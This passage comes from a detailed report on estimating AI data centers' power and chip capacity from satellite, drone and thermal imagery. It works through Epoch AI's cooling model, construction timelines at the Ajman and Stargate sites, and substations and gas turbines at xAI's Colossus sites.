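| Colossus 2, September 2025 | 200 MW | 239 MW of IT power, from the filing | 0.84 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 850 MW of IT power | 946 MW of IT power, from the filing | 0.90 |

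Estimates this rough can still reveal a large exaggeration. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling at a site claimed to have a capacity of 1 GW. Even if the true cooling capacity had been twice the estimate, it would have been only 700 MW.

### The effect of operating conditions

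The same cooling unit can reject very different amounts of heat depending on how its owner runs it. Based on manufacturers' specifications, Epoch AI says that actual cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what its model predicts, although it hasn't seen errors that large in practice. Fan speed is one reason, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that analysts can't tell how fast the fans they count are turning.

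Water temperature is another source of error. MSP Channel's *Johnson Controls releases second data centre reference* describes a manufacturer's design for very large AI sites in which warmer water reduces the number of chillers by 27%, so each remaining chiller must do about 37% more work. An analyst who counted the chillers correctly but assumed the usual colder water would underestimate the site's capacity by 27%. This error could become more common as new chips accept warmer water, unless Epoch AI updates the specifications behind its regression.

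Other features of the same design could lead to overestimates. It includes redundant chillers, which raise the chiller count but not the site's heat output at full load. Chillers packed closely together also warm the air that their neighbors draw in, so a large array may perform worse than a single unit's specifications suggest. Johnson Controls estimates that reducing this "heat island" effect could save the site 20 MW of peak power. The figures come from the manufacturer and describe a design rather than a working site.

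### Microsoft Fairwater

Misidentifying the type of cooling equipment can cause a much larger error than any of these. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater for cooling towers, its model gave 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) now gives the first building 369 MW of IT power. At the default peak PUE of 1.2 for big cloud companies, that is about 440 MW of facility power, so the original estimate was three to four times too high.

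The fans can be mistaken for those on a cooling tower because they are about the same size. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure* describes 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 m) across, that blow air over large heat exchangers along the outside of the building. The water inside the heat exchangers circulates in a sealed loop and does not evaporate. If all 172 fans serve the first building, each supports about 2 MW of IT power. The slightly smaller fans at Omaha have a nominal capacity of 15 MW each.

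A cooling tower can remove more heat per fan than a dry cooler, mainly because water evaporates into the air. A fan 6.1 m across with air passing through it at 8 meters a second moves about 230 cubic meters of air a second. If that air warms by 10 K in a dry cooler, it carries away about 2.8 MW. In a cooling tower, the air also picks up water vapor, so each kilogram of air can carry away several times as much heat.

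Epoch AI caught the mistake because the result was absurd. A site with a few real towers and a few dry coolers could produce a smaller error of the same kind, and an estimate 50% too high might go unnoticed. Drone images from the side can help tell the two apart. A series of satellite images from cold days could also help, because towers under heavy load should sometimes produce a visible plume and a sealed loop should not. The local water utility's records would be better, but an outside analyst may not have them.

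Fairwater's power remained uncertain even apart from this mistake. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (November 2025) put each building at around a gigawatt, more than twice the current figure for the first building. Epoch AI warned at the time that its Fairwater estimates were more speculative than its others. It now bases them on images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and chip information, and doesn't list the cooling model among its sources for the site.

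Fairwater also has a good deal of equipment that isn't for AI. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, describes a separate air-cooled building for data storage and ordinary processors. According to Data Center Frontier, about 10% of the site's capacity is for older or general-purpose servers, which use outside air for cooling. The formulas attribute all IT power to AI servers and their supporting equipment, so an analyst who included the separate building's cooling would overestimate the number of AI chips at the site.

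### Amazon's buildings

Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover the standard Amazon Web Services (AWS) building, which has no obvious external fans to count. The heat presumably leaves through openings that are hard to see from directly overhead.

This gap is significant because Amazon's New Carlisle site is the largest known AI data center by IT power, according to Epoch AI. Evidently, the computing capacity of even a large campus that attracts notice can be hard to estimate from its cooling equipment.

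For buildings like these, an analyst needs other evidence, and much of it comes from the owner. In the United States, for example, a data center with diesel generators normally needs an air quality permit, and the application gives the number and capacity of the generators. Epoch AI uses their total capacity as a guide to the site's peak power, because owners often buy enough backup to cover it. But some buy much less, and this is increasingly common at the largest AI sites.

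The owner of a covert site would presumably not publish a permit application or announce its plans, and could copy a design with no visible fans. Denser racks may make such designs less practical, but an owner who cared more about secrecy than efficiency could spread the chips across a larger building. An analyst who found the building might then have little basis for estimating its capacity, though the building would still need a power supply and release heat.

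### Heim and Pilz's doubts

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Heim and Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips at a site, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from images. Epoch AI, which launched its database about a year later, has resolved only part of this difficulty.

The doubt about power has weakened the most. At a site with visible cooling equipment of a known type, an image can support an estimate of power capacity that is usually within a factor of 1.4, which is useful for ranking sites or checking a company's claims. But Heim and Pilz's doubt was about consumption, and counting fans gives only capacity, because a hall with half its racks empty can have the same chillers outside as a full one. The Federation of American Scientists also treats Epoch AI's figures as approximations of capacity, not measurements of energy use.

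The chip type remains uncertain because the cooling model can't distinguish one chip from another. Epoch AI gets the type from disclosures or from its knowledge of the owner and the date. This works well for Google or Microsoft, whose purchases can be traced, but it would work badly for an unknown owner with smuggled or stockpiled chips, which is the case that matters most for enforcing an agreement.

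If the chip type is unknown, the number of chips is uncertain too. The 103 MW that supports about 50,000 B200s in one Abilene hall could instead support about 70,000 older H100s, based on their power figures. The hall would then have 40% more chips but only a little over half the computing capacity, and its cooling equipment could look the same.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests using images taken during construction, before the roof hides the interior. These sometimes show the foundations of a hall, from which an analyst might work out how many rows of racks it will hold. Lockwood gives the power of a row of racks at Fairwater as 1,360 kW, so a count of rows there would convert fairly directly into megawatts. This count would be a useful check on the cooling model because it doesn't depend on fans, but it would require a sharp image at the right moment and knowledge of how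 much power each row uses. It wouldn't identify the chips either.

Errors in the power estimate and in the assumed chip type multiply. Suppose an analyst estimates 100 MW of IT power at a site whose owner is unknown. The computing capacity would be about 48,000 H100e with chips like those at Huawei's Horinger site, and about 124,000 H100e with chips like those at Abilene. If the power estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the range widens to between 34,000 and 173,000 H100e. If an agreement set its limit at 100,000 H100e, the analyst couldn't tell from the cooling equipment alone whether the site was over it.

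## Following construction through dated images

From a series of dated images, an analyst can work out when each part of a site appeared, how fast the builders are working and whether they have stopped, then compare the dates with the owner's announcements. Epoch AI, for example, observed that work on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site paused in January 2025, a sign that the phase would take longer than planned. Images taken before the roof went on may also show the interior.

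An analyst can date an event only to the interval between the last image without it and the first image with it. Epoch AI can get low-resolution images about every three days, weather permitting, but high-resolution ones only sporadically. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) describes a Texas campus that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI. On January 18, 2026, steel framing had just started on the first building, and by April 14 the roof was going on, so these two observations date the start of the roof only to within three months.

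### The stages and the images that show them

The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight stages, ending with commissioning, the testing of finished systems before they enter service. The table adds the kind of image that can date each stage. These image types are inferred from Epoch AI's practice, the images of the Ajman site described below, and the size of the features an analyst needs to see.

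| Stage | 10 m images | Sub-meter images |
|---|---|---|
| Site clearing | Can date it | Add fences, vehicles and storage units |
| Layout of the halls | Show large outlines and roads | Show the number and shape of buildings |
| Foundations | Show a change of color at best | Show which parts the builders have finished |
| Steel framing | Too coarse for thin beams | Show which parts of the frame are up |
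| Roofing | Can date it | Show gaps in the roof |
| Cladding (outer walls) | Too coarse | Hard to see from directly above |
| Electrical and cooling equipment | Show blurred strips | Can date it and count the units |
| Commissioning | Show almost nothing | Show almost nothing |

The buildings on a large campus are at different stages of construction at the same time. On April 14, Epoch AI saw steel going up on three of Shackelford's ten planned buildings, one of which was also getting its roof. An analyst therefore has to date each building separately.

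Land clearing is easier to date than most construction stages, and it is a good sign that construction will follow. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) counts 136 GW of projects that had reached this stage, with only one project cancelled. SynMax sells satellite data on energy projects, and the cancelled project was a solar farm, so the total isn't specific to data centers. Many of the projects also may not have had time to fail.

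A finished roof helps predict when a data center will start operating. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If either the cooling or the power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI postpones the estimated start date until there is evidence of both.

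A building can go up much faster than its equipment can be installed. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, followed a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, that the developer DataOne is building for the cloud company Nebius. In September 2025, an executive said that the first 50 MW building was about to be delivered. Images from that month showed chillers being installed on the roof, but only enough for 25 MW, and on December 15 workers were still installing the rest. At a site in Denton, Texas, an image from October 29, 2025, showed several buildings with no chillers at all. Its owner, Core Scientific, had promised 250 MW across several sites by the end of the year, and Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that it would miss that deadline.

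Commissioning is the hardest stage to assign a date to, partly because companies define its end differently. According to Epoch AI, some call a site operational when it starts to draw power, and others when its computers come online.

### What open foundations reveal

The Federation of American Scientists suggests counting rows of racks from the open foundations. This requires sub-meter images, because the rows are only a few meters apart, and it is only possible before the roof covers them.

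An analyst can't determine a data hall's power from its layout alone. The company building the Ajman site said it would have 20 data halls of 5 MW each. A 5 MW hall could hold 500 ordinary racks at 10 kW each, or 50 AI racks at 100 kW each. An analyst who already had a power estimate from the cooling equipment could divide it by the number of racks. A high result would be a valuable clue that the racks are used for AI, but it could mislead if the owner left part of the floor empty. The Federation of American Scientists gives no worked example, so the method's accuracy is unknown.

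The floor may be visible only briefly before the roof covers it. At Ajman, part of the floor was still open in late August 2025, almost five months after an image showed unfinished foundations. Work moved faster at another OpenAI campus, in Milam County, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) reports that small sections of foundation had appeared by January 4, 2026, and that the first building was getting its roof by March 23, 11 weeks later. An analyst who bought a sharp image every three months could miss the open floor. Monthly images would be safer, and at the $3,250 minimum for a new Pléiades Neo image, they would cost $39,000 a year. An analyst might afford that for one important site, but not for thousands of construction sites that might be warehouses.

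### Khazna's site in Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists' study of Ajman is a detailed public example of checking a builder's claims against images. Khazna Data Centers, a company in the United Arab Emirates, is building a 100 MW AI data center in Ajman. The study uses eight images taken between May 2024 and November 2025, two of them from Sentinel-2.

The earliest image, from May 3, 2024, shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. Khazna had not yet announced the site. A Sentinel-2 image from October 14 shows the outline of the perimeter and a dark line inside it. Khazna announced the next day that it had broken ground, and the image supports this. A sharper image from November 16 shows that the dark line was a road under construction.

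The images give less support to the company's next claim, made on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, with bare ground at the eastern end of the building. The Federation of American Scientists considers it impossible that the builders finished the steel structures in the following 18 days, and later images make the case much stronger. On May 28 and June 10, pale slabs, probably concrete, were still spreading over the dark foundation layer. Even on August 22, the metal frame was only nearing completion, and the eastern end was still exposed. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the building did not have a complete steel frame in April.

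The completion date also slipped. In October 2024, Khazna expected the data center to be operational by the third quarter of 2025, according to Zawya's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW*. MEED's *Construction begins on Khazna data centre in Ajman* (2024) gave a construction time of 15 months. In April 2025, MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* reported that the company was promising only an "initial project phase", due in December 2026. The delay is at least 15 months, and longer for the whole building if other phases follow.

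The images showed early on that the first date was unrealistic, since a building without complete foundations in April was unlikely to be running by September. The new date is more plausible because it falls 26 months after the announcement, within the 18 to 30 months that the Federation of American Scientists cites as typical from concept to commissioning. The Sentinel-2 image from November 13, 2025, shows the roof well advanced. In February 2026, Khazna was still aiming for December 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Khazna's 100MW Liquid-Cooled AI Data Hub Sets New Standard in the UAE* (2026).

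A similar study could be harder to do. During the war with Iran in 2026, a satellite company that many journalists use indefinitely stopped releasing images of the Middle East, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). If several months of images are missing, a construction series could leave out the open foundations or the arrival of the chillers.

### SynMax's forecast of delays

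On April 16, 2026, the *Financial Times* published SynMax's finding that almost 40% of US data center projects due that year were at risk of falling behind schedule. SynMax also found that 60% of the projects due in 2027 had not begun construction, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that projects involving Microsoft, OpenAI and others would miss their deadlines by more than three months.

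SynMax watches for two events, the clearing of land and the appearance of the first structure. It then uses the history of earlier projects to estimate when the new one will come online. PYMNTS reports that SynMax also compares its observations with construction benchmarks from IIR Energy, a research firm. Tom's Hardware mentions permits and interviews as further checks, but SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* says that the company uses neither. The interviews may have been the newspaper's own. SynMax gives four examples, identified only by code:

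| Project | Land cleared | First structure | Company's date | SynMax's median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC01 | September 3, 2025 | March 3, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | April 20, 2027 |
| CMH-02-1 | July 12, 2025 | November 13, 2025 | June 30, 2026 | December 31, 2026 |
| CMH-02-2 | February 21, 2026 | March 24, 2026 | December 31, 2027 | May 11, 2027 |
| CLT04 | March 13, 2026 | None by April 23, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | December 12, 2027 |

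For each of the three projects with a structure, the estimate falls exactly 413 days after the structure appeared. The model seems to have added the same typical interval each time, whatever the size of the building or the state of its power supply. This doesn't always predict a delay, and the estimate for CMH-02-2 is more than seven months earlier than the company's own date. A single interval is easy to apply to hundreds of sites, but it can't account for an unusually fast builder or a missing transformer, so these forecasts are better suited to a large group of projects than to one site.

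The 40% also depends on which projects SynMax counted and which of their announced dates it used. A dispute over a similar figure shows how much these choices matter. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (February 2026) reported the data firm Sightline Climate's estimate that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could face delays. Up to 11 GW of the planned capacity showed no signs of construction, although data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build.

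Knuhtsen and colleagues, who work for SemiAnalysis, objected that Sightline had counted speculative projects that nobody should have expected to finish in 2026. For instance, one company had announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images showed no physical progress. SemiAnalysis' own forecast of the capacity that big cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, and the objection applied only to Sightline's figure, not SynMax's. Both sides could still be right, because many announced projects can be late without much effect on a forecast that didn't assume they would finish on time.

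### What happened at the named sites

The companies rejected SynMax's findings. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that its construction was on schedule and would accelerate, and Oracle said each data center it was developing for OpenAI was on time. SB Energy, the developer of the Milam County campus, said the campus was on pace to be one of the fastest data centers of its kind ever delivered. Nebius said its project was on schedule.

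At Shackelford, SynMax saw six cleared plots in early April, with signs of development on only one, according to Tom's Hardware. This probably understated the progress, since Epoch AI saw steel on three buildings in mid-April. SynMax also thought that one building might be ready by the end of 2026 but that 2027 was more realistic, and this forecast has held up better. Epoch AI reported no computing power online in July, and a state filing gives February 15, 2027, as the completion date for the first building. Epoch AI adds six months for installation and commissioning, so it expects the building to be operational in August 2027. Adding SynMax's 413 days to the start of steel framing in January would give early March 2027.

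Vantage promised only to hand the first building over to the tenant by late 2026, not to have it running, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). It could therefore miss its date by only a couple of months. Some reports implied a larger promise, and Tom's Hardware took late 2026 as the delivery date for the whole campus. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) includes an image from October 18 that shows construction well advanced. The campus did not get a permit for enough gas engines to power all of it until November.

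At Milam, SynMax saw only one building under construction. It is due to be delivered by October 2026, according to regulatory filings cited by Epoch AI. In July 2026, the site had no computing power online. Epoch AI expects the whole campus to be running at the end of 2028. Comparable sites took a median of 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing to 1 GW, which would point to about the start of 2028, but Epoch AI added a year because delays are more likely than speedups.

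The evidence from Vineland is contradictory. On March 9, 2026, SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site, found the first building's cooling equipment installed but uniformly cold, and concluded that the building was not operating. Knuhtsen and colleagues had estimated that about 25 MW was energized there by mid-December. One of these findings may be wrong, or the building may have had power before its computers were working. Either way, Vineland was far behind its original public target of 100 MW by the end of 2025. Nebius could still have been on schedule under its contract with Microsoft if the contract set later dates.

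Images of steady construction can also fail to reveal a delay. OpenAI's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, had foundations underway in February 2026, though Cleanview, a company that tracks such projects, reports that nothing had risen above them by April. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the campus to be delayed until 2029 because the gas pipeline that would feed its power plant lacks approval. The evidence for this delay came from regulators' records.

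### From checking a site to finding one

All of these analysts knew where to look because Khazna, OpenAI and Nebius had publicized their projects, and none of the companies was trying to hide construction. The cases show that outsiders can check progress at a known site and sometimes catch an owner exaggerating, but not that anyone could have found the site without being told about it.

In the first Ajman image, taken five months before the announcement, the site consisted of fenced yards and storage units, with a housing development going up nearby. Automated change detection could have flagged the disturbed ground, but it would presumably have flagged the houses too. The equipment that distinguishes a data center from a warehouse arrives at the seventh of the eight stages. If it arrives around the time the roof is finished, Epoch AI's default of 150 days implies that an inspector would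 have about five months between recognizing the site and the start of operation, or less if the equipment arrives later.

An owner could skip most of the construction sequence by converting an existing building, as xAI did with a disused one for Colossus 1. Images would then show new equipment outside, but no clearing, foundations or steel. The Federation of American Scientists warns that smaller data centers can occupy existing commercial or industrial buildings without the features visible at large sites.

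Once an analyst suspects that a building is a covert data center, perhaps because of a leak or a permit, years of free archived Sentinel-2 images can show when builders cleared the land and added the roof. The owner can't withdraw these images. But satellites take sharp images mainly of places that customers have requested, so there may be none from the weeks when the building's floor was visible from above.

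## Substations, gas turbines and fiber connections

Analysts can also estimate a data center's size from its power equipment, even where they can't count fans, as at Amazon's standard buildings. This gives only an upper limit on the load, because owners install more capacity than they use. The limit holds only if the analysts have found every source of power.

### What the equipment can carry

A substation's capacity depends on its transformers and on the lines that enter it. For an ordinary three-phase line:

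power = √3 × voltage × current

At 1,000 amperes, a 138-kilovolt line delivers about 240 MW and a 345-kilovolt line about 600 MW. A photograph gives some clues to a line's voltage but doesn't show its current. Higher voltages need wider gaps between the wires and usually taller towers, whose shadows can be visible at 50 cm per pixel even when the wires are not.

Transformers get bigger with both power and voltage, so size is only a rough guide to either. Fans on a transformer's radiators increase the power it can carry, and a unit that can carry 60 MW without them might carry 100 MW with them. Many substations also have a spare transformer. If a site has two 100 MW transformers and each must be able to carry the whole load when the other fails, the site can rely on only 100 MW, and adding their capacities would give twice that.

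| Equipment counted | Why the load may be lower | Why the load may be higher |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Spares, room for growth, other customers | On-site turbines or another substation |
| Gas turbines | Spares, idle units, units at part power | Grid power as well |
| Backup generators | Spares | The owner bought backup for only part of the load |

A switchyard routes power between lines without changing the voltage, so it generally has no transformers to count. The Federation of American Scientists says the cables from a substation to a data hall can run underground. So an analyst may be unable to tell which of two neighboring buildings a substation feeds.

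Indoor substations are even harder to assess from above. Some use gas-insulated switchgear, which packs high-voltage parts into sealed metal enclosures and needs much less space than open-air equipment. Others are ordinary transformers that the utility has put indoors to reduce noise. Both look like plain buildings, and their area is a poor guide to their capacity. At Ajman, for example, the utility's power station occupies a white-roofed rectangular building northwest of Khazna's site. It predates the data center, so its location doesn't show whether it supplies Khazna or how much of its capacity Khazna could use.

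### The third substation at Colossus 1

Colossus 1 shows that a substation can be very useful, but that the estimate depends heavily on outside information. Hardiman reports in *Environmental groups say xAI violating federal law with turbines* that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, built it in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), marked two substations on a satellite image of the area, giving 8 MW for an existing one to the northeast and 150 MW for a planned one to the northwest.

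An image from October 19, 2025, shows a third substation to the southeast. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW because it is about as large as the northwestern one. This is consistent with what MLGW reported in May 2025. xAI was then receiving 150 MW, with 8 MW from the existing substation and 142 MW from the new one. It had requested another 150 MW, and a further substation was under construction to provide it.

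The Federation of American Scientists calls its inference broadly accurate, but takes the difference between 142 and 150 MW as a sign that images may not allow exact estimates. The two figures may simply measure different things. MLGW had agreed to supply 150 MW in total, including 8 MW from the old substation, which leaves 142 MW. That is the power delivered, while the earlier 150 MW figure was probably the capacity of the equipment.

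The agreement is also weak support for estimating capacity from area. MLGW had published the capacity five months before the satellite took the image. The comparison was also easy because the two substations serve the same customer on the same utility's network and probably share a design. An analyst in another country might have no substation of known capacity to compare with. Still, the total of 300 MW from the grid is much more precise than the 200 to 500 MW range that Epoch AI's cooling model gave for the site.

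The Federation of American Scientists gives the old substation's capacity as 8 MW, but MLGW described 8 MW as the amount xAI drew from it. If the substation also served other customers, its capacity could be larger, and an analyst who assigned all of it to xAI would overestimate xAI's load.

The factory's existing substation supplied under 3% of the 300 MW, so reusing the building still required two new substations, which a series of images would show clearly. An owner who wanted to avoid this visible construction could choose a closed aluminum smelter instead, since a large one would already have a connection of several hundred megawatts.

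### Counting turbines at Colossus 1

Gas turbines supplemented the grid supply. According to the timeline in the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, xAI began installing them shortly after the project was announced on June 5, 2024. Local residents were the first to notice them. On August 1, the law center, a nonprofit that represents environmental and civil rights groups, asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits issued for the turbines, and the department had none. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

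The law center then arranged a flight over the site with Southwings, a group that provides aircraft for conservation work. The photographs, one of them dated March 31, 2025, showed 35 turbines, more than double the number in the application. The flight added this count to residents' reports from months earlier, although the Federation of American Scientists says that overhead images led to the discovery of the unpermitted turbines. The federation points out that a satellite image could have supported the same count, since the turbines' exhaust stacks and air intakes are visible from above.

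Memphis's mayor replied that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. A visible-light photograph could not settle this, so the law center commissioned a second flight with a thermal camera. By its account, the images from April 24 showed more than 30 turbines in operation. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *xAI built an illegal power plant to power its data center* (2026) reproduces one image, which shows red flares along two sides of a black and white building.

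Running turbines are unusually well suited to this kind of test because their exhaust typically leaves at around 500°C, far hotter than anything a data center's cooling equipment releases. The aircraft was also close enough to distinguish individual turbines, which a thermal satellite with 100 m pixels could not do. But heat doesn't indicate how much electricity a turbine is producing, since a turbine at half power is also hot and one that stopped an hour earlier may still be warm.

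The legal significance of the count was less clear. The Federation of American Scientists states that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and that the 35 clearly violated them. The law center contradicts this, saying that the county had no permits on file in August 2024 and approved the 15 turbines only on July 2, 2025. By those dates, none of the 35 had a permit when the aircraft flew over. The law center was a party to the dispute, but Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom, also dates the permit to July 2025. County officials maintained that the turbines didn't need one, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, and the law center says that the July decision also exempted temporary turbines in general. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restated that even portable and temporary turbines require permits.

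Accounts also differ about why xAI removed the extra turbines. The law center says the removal came after June 17, 2025, when it gave notice that it intended to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organization. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* says that xAI removed them only after receiving its permit. The permit came 15 days after the notice, and a sharp image taken between those dates could have shown whether the removal had already begun.

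The law center appealed the permit and the county's exemption, but the local air pollution board dismissed the appeals as moot in December 2025. A satellite image from October 19 had already shown 12 turbines, and the Federation of American Scientists concluded that xAI was keeping to its limit of 15. The image supports that conclusion only for the number of turbines on that day. It doesn't show how much they emitted or whether others had been installed and removed since July.

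Exhaust gas is another possible sign of operation. A study reported by *TIME* and mentioned in the law center's timeline used NASA data and found 3% more nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived. Changes in weather or traffic could easily produce a difference that small, so on its own it is much weaker evidence than a picture of hot turbines.

### The same dispute at Southaven

xAI did much the same at Southaven, Mississippi, the site of the gas plant for Colossus 2. An affiliate bought a former Duke power plant there in July 2025. That month, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports, the state regulator told xAI that the turbines would be exempt from permits because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year. An analyst who looked only at the data center would have missed its main power supply.

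Neighbors began complaining about the noise in November 2025. The Southern Environmental Law Center calls this the first public indication that unpermitted turbines were running there. Epoch AI was also watching the site around then, and in notes quoted by 404 Media it observed that the turbines looked connected, with little construction around them, and that a battery facility looked complete. It took this, along with Musk's posts, as evidence that the first chips were operating, although a connected turbine can be idle.

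In late January 2026, Floodlight got better evidence by flying a thermal drone over the Southaven plant, which was largely hidden from public view on the ground. Floodlight counted 27 turbines, and experts who studied the thermal images concluded that 15 were running. Public records showed that xAI had used at least 18 since November. The two figures are compatible because a thermal image shows only which turbines are hot when it is taken.

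The 27 turbines could generate at least 495 MW, according to the NAACP's complaint, or about 18 MW each on average. If the 15 hot ones were of average size and running at full power, they were producing about 275 MW. This is close to the 239 MW of IT power that Epoch AI later derived for the first group of computers at Colossus 2. The match may be partly luck, since the turbines could have been running at part power and the data center also needed electricity for cooling. Still, counting only the hot turbines gives an estimate much closer to the likely load than counting all 27.

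The law center reports that xAI added six turbines in March 2026, and the total in court filings was 57 by June, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). At the same average size, 57 turbines would have a capacity of about 1,050 MW, which fits a data center that was approaching a gigawatt. In July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 59 turbines, based on regulators' emails.

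These later totals came from documents, although recent commercial satellite images were sharp enough for anyone to count the turbines. The plaintiffs say that each turbine is over 100 feet (30 m) long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down Gas* (2026). That is about 60 pixels in a 50 cm image and three in a free Sentinel-2 image. Southaven was by then one of the most closely watched power plants of its kind, so an unknown site could presumably double its turbines with much less risk of public notice, unless someone routinely checked new images of it.

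The legal outcome is still open. Mississippi approved 41 turbines in March 2026, and the NAACP sued in April over the ones without permits. At the end of July, SpaceXAI agreed with the state regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The company said full removal would take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). On October 30, a federal judge ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" and let the lawsuit continue, though Stan notes that the judge accepted that the regulator had told the company they were exempt.

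Confirming from overhead images that the temporary turbines have been removed will be harder than it was at Colossus 1, because permitted turbines can arrive while the temporary ones leave. A drop in the total number of turbines is therefore no longer enough to confirm the removal. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines to power Mississippi data* describes one such addition. An analyst would have to match each turbine to the permit, perhaps by looking for trailers under the temporary ones, and side views from a drone would help.

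### Why fiber is a weak signature

Following fiber-optic cables is a poor way to find a data center. The trench for a cable is often less than a meter wide, so it covers only a pixel or two in a commercial image, and workers usually fill it in soon after laying the cable. The strip of disturbed soil may stay visible for longer, but water pipes and buried power lines leave similar strips. Long routes also need small huts for signal amplifiers, typically every 80 to 100 km. The huts stay visible after construction, but they look like many other utility buildings and serve everyone who uses the route.

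Analysts can't determine bandwidth from an image, even one that shows an open cable trench. A cable with several thousand fibers may be only about 3 cm thick. How much data each fiber carries depends on the electronics at its ends, which are indoors, and many fibers in a new cable may carry no data.

A training site may not need an unusual connection in any case. Most of the traffic during training is between chips in the same data center. A text collection of 40 terabytes, enough for roughly 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), would take about nine hours to arrive over a 10-gigabit-per-second line, which an ordinary office can rent:

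40 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 32,000 seconds

The owner could send out a finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, over the same line in under half an hour. Video would take much longer, but the owner could bring it in on disks. Training one model across several distant sites would require far more bandwidth between them, though the extra fibers could share a single trench.

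No one appears to have published a case of locating a data center by its fiber route. Epoch AI doesn't mention fiber among its sources of leads, and the Federation of American Scientists doesn't include it in the features it looks for in images. Fiber could still help, since a cable company may need permission to dig along a public road, which would leave a record, and its staff know where the cable ends. A government that controlled both the records and the staff could keep that information from outsiders.

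## Thermal images of working sites

Counting a site's chillers and transformers does not show whether any of them are in use. Epoch AI could not confirm from a March 7, 2026 image of Stargate Abilene that buildings 5 to 8 were operating, although they had roofs and the substation looked complete. A running building releases far more heat than an idle one, so a thermal image might show which are running, depending on how sharp the image is and what else nearby is warm.

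### From radiation to temperature

A warmer surface emits more infrared radiation, and thermal sensors measure it at wavelengths that pass through air fairly well. What reaches a satellite is approximately:

L = τ × [ε × B(T) + (1 − ε) × S] + A

B(T) is the radiation from a perfect emitter at temperature T. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of B(T) that the real surface emits. The surface also reflects some radiation from the sky, S. The air lets through a fraction τ of the total and adds its own radiation, A.

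The simplest way to get a temperature is to treat the surface as a perfect emitter and ignore the air. The result is the brightness temperature, which for Landsat is:

brightness temperature = K₂ ÷ ln(K₁ ÷ L + 1)

K₁ and K₂ are constants for the sensor. Converting brightness temperature to the surface's actual temperature requires estimates of the surface's emissivity and the atmospheric conditions.

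Near 27°C, the radiation in Landsat's thermal band rises by about 1.5% per degree, so an emissivity error of 0.02 shifts the calculated temperature by roughly 1°C. Such errors are easy to make because analysts usually infer emissivity from land cover. *Dynamics of Urban Heat Island in Lafia, Nasarawa State of Nigeria* (2025), for example, calculated temperature partly from the share of land under vegetation. Vegetation cover doesn't distinguish a painted roof from a bare metal one, which emits little thermal radiation, reflects the cold sky and can look far colder than it is.

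Humid air absorbs more of the surface's radiation than dry air does. If 80% gets through, a difference of 10 K between two surfaces looks like about 8 K, and if half gets through, about 5 K. Cloud blocks the view completely, so the sensor records the cloud tops instead. *HeatCast* (2026), a collection of Landsat temperatures for 124 US cities, uses only the least cloudy scene of each month and falls back on up to twenty others before marking the month as missing.

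Temperature differences within one image are more reliable than absolute temperatures, because neighboring surfaces share the same air. *HeatMat* (2026) simulated surface temperatures in a district of Detroit and produced a pattern of warm and cool places very similar to Landsat's, but the absolute values differed. It attributes the difference to corrections missing from the Landsat image.

### Sun, wind and roofs

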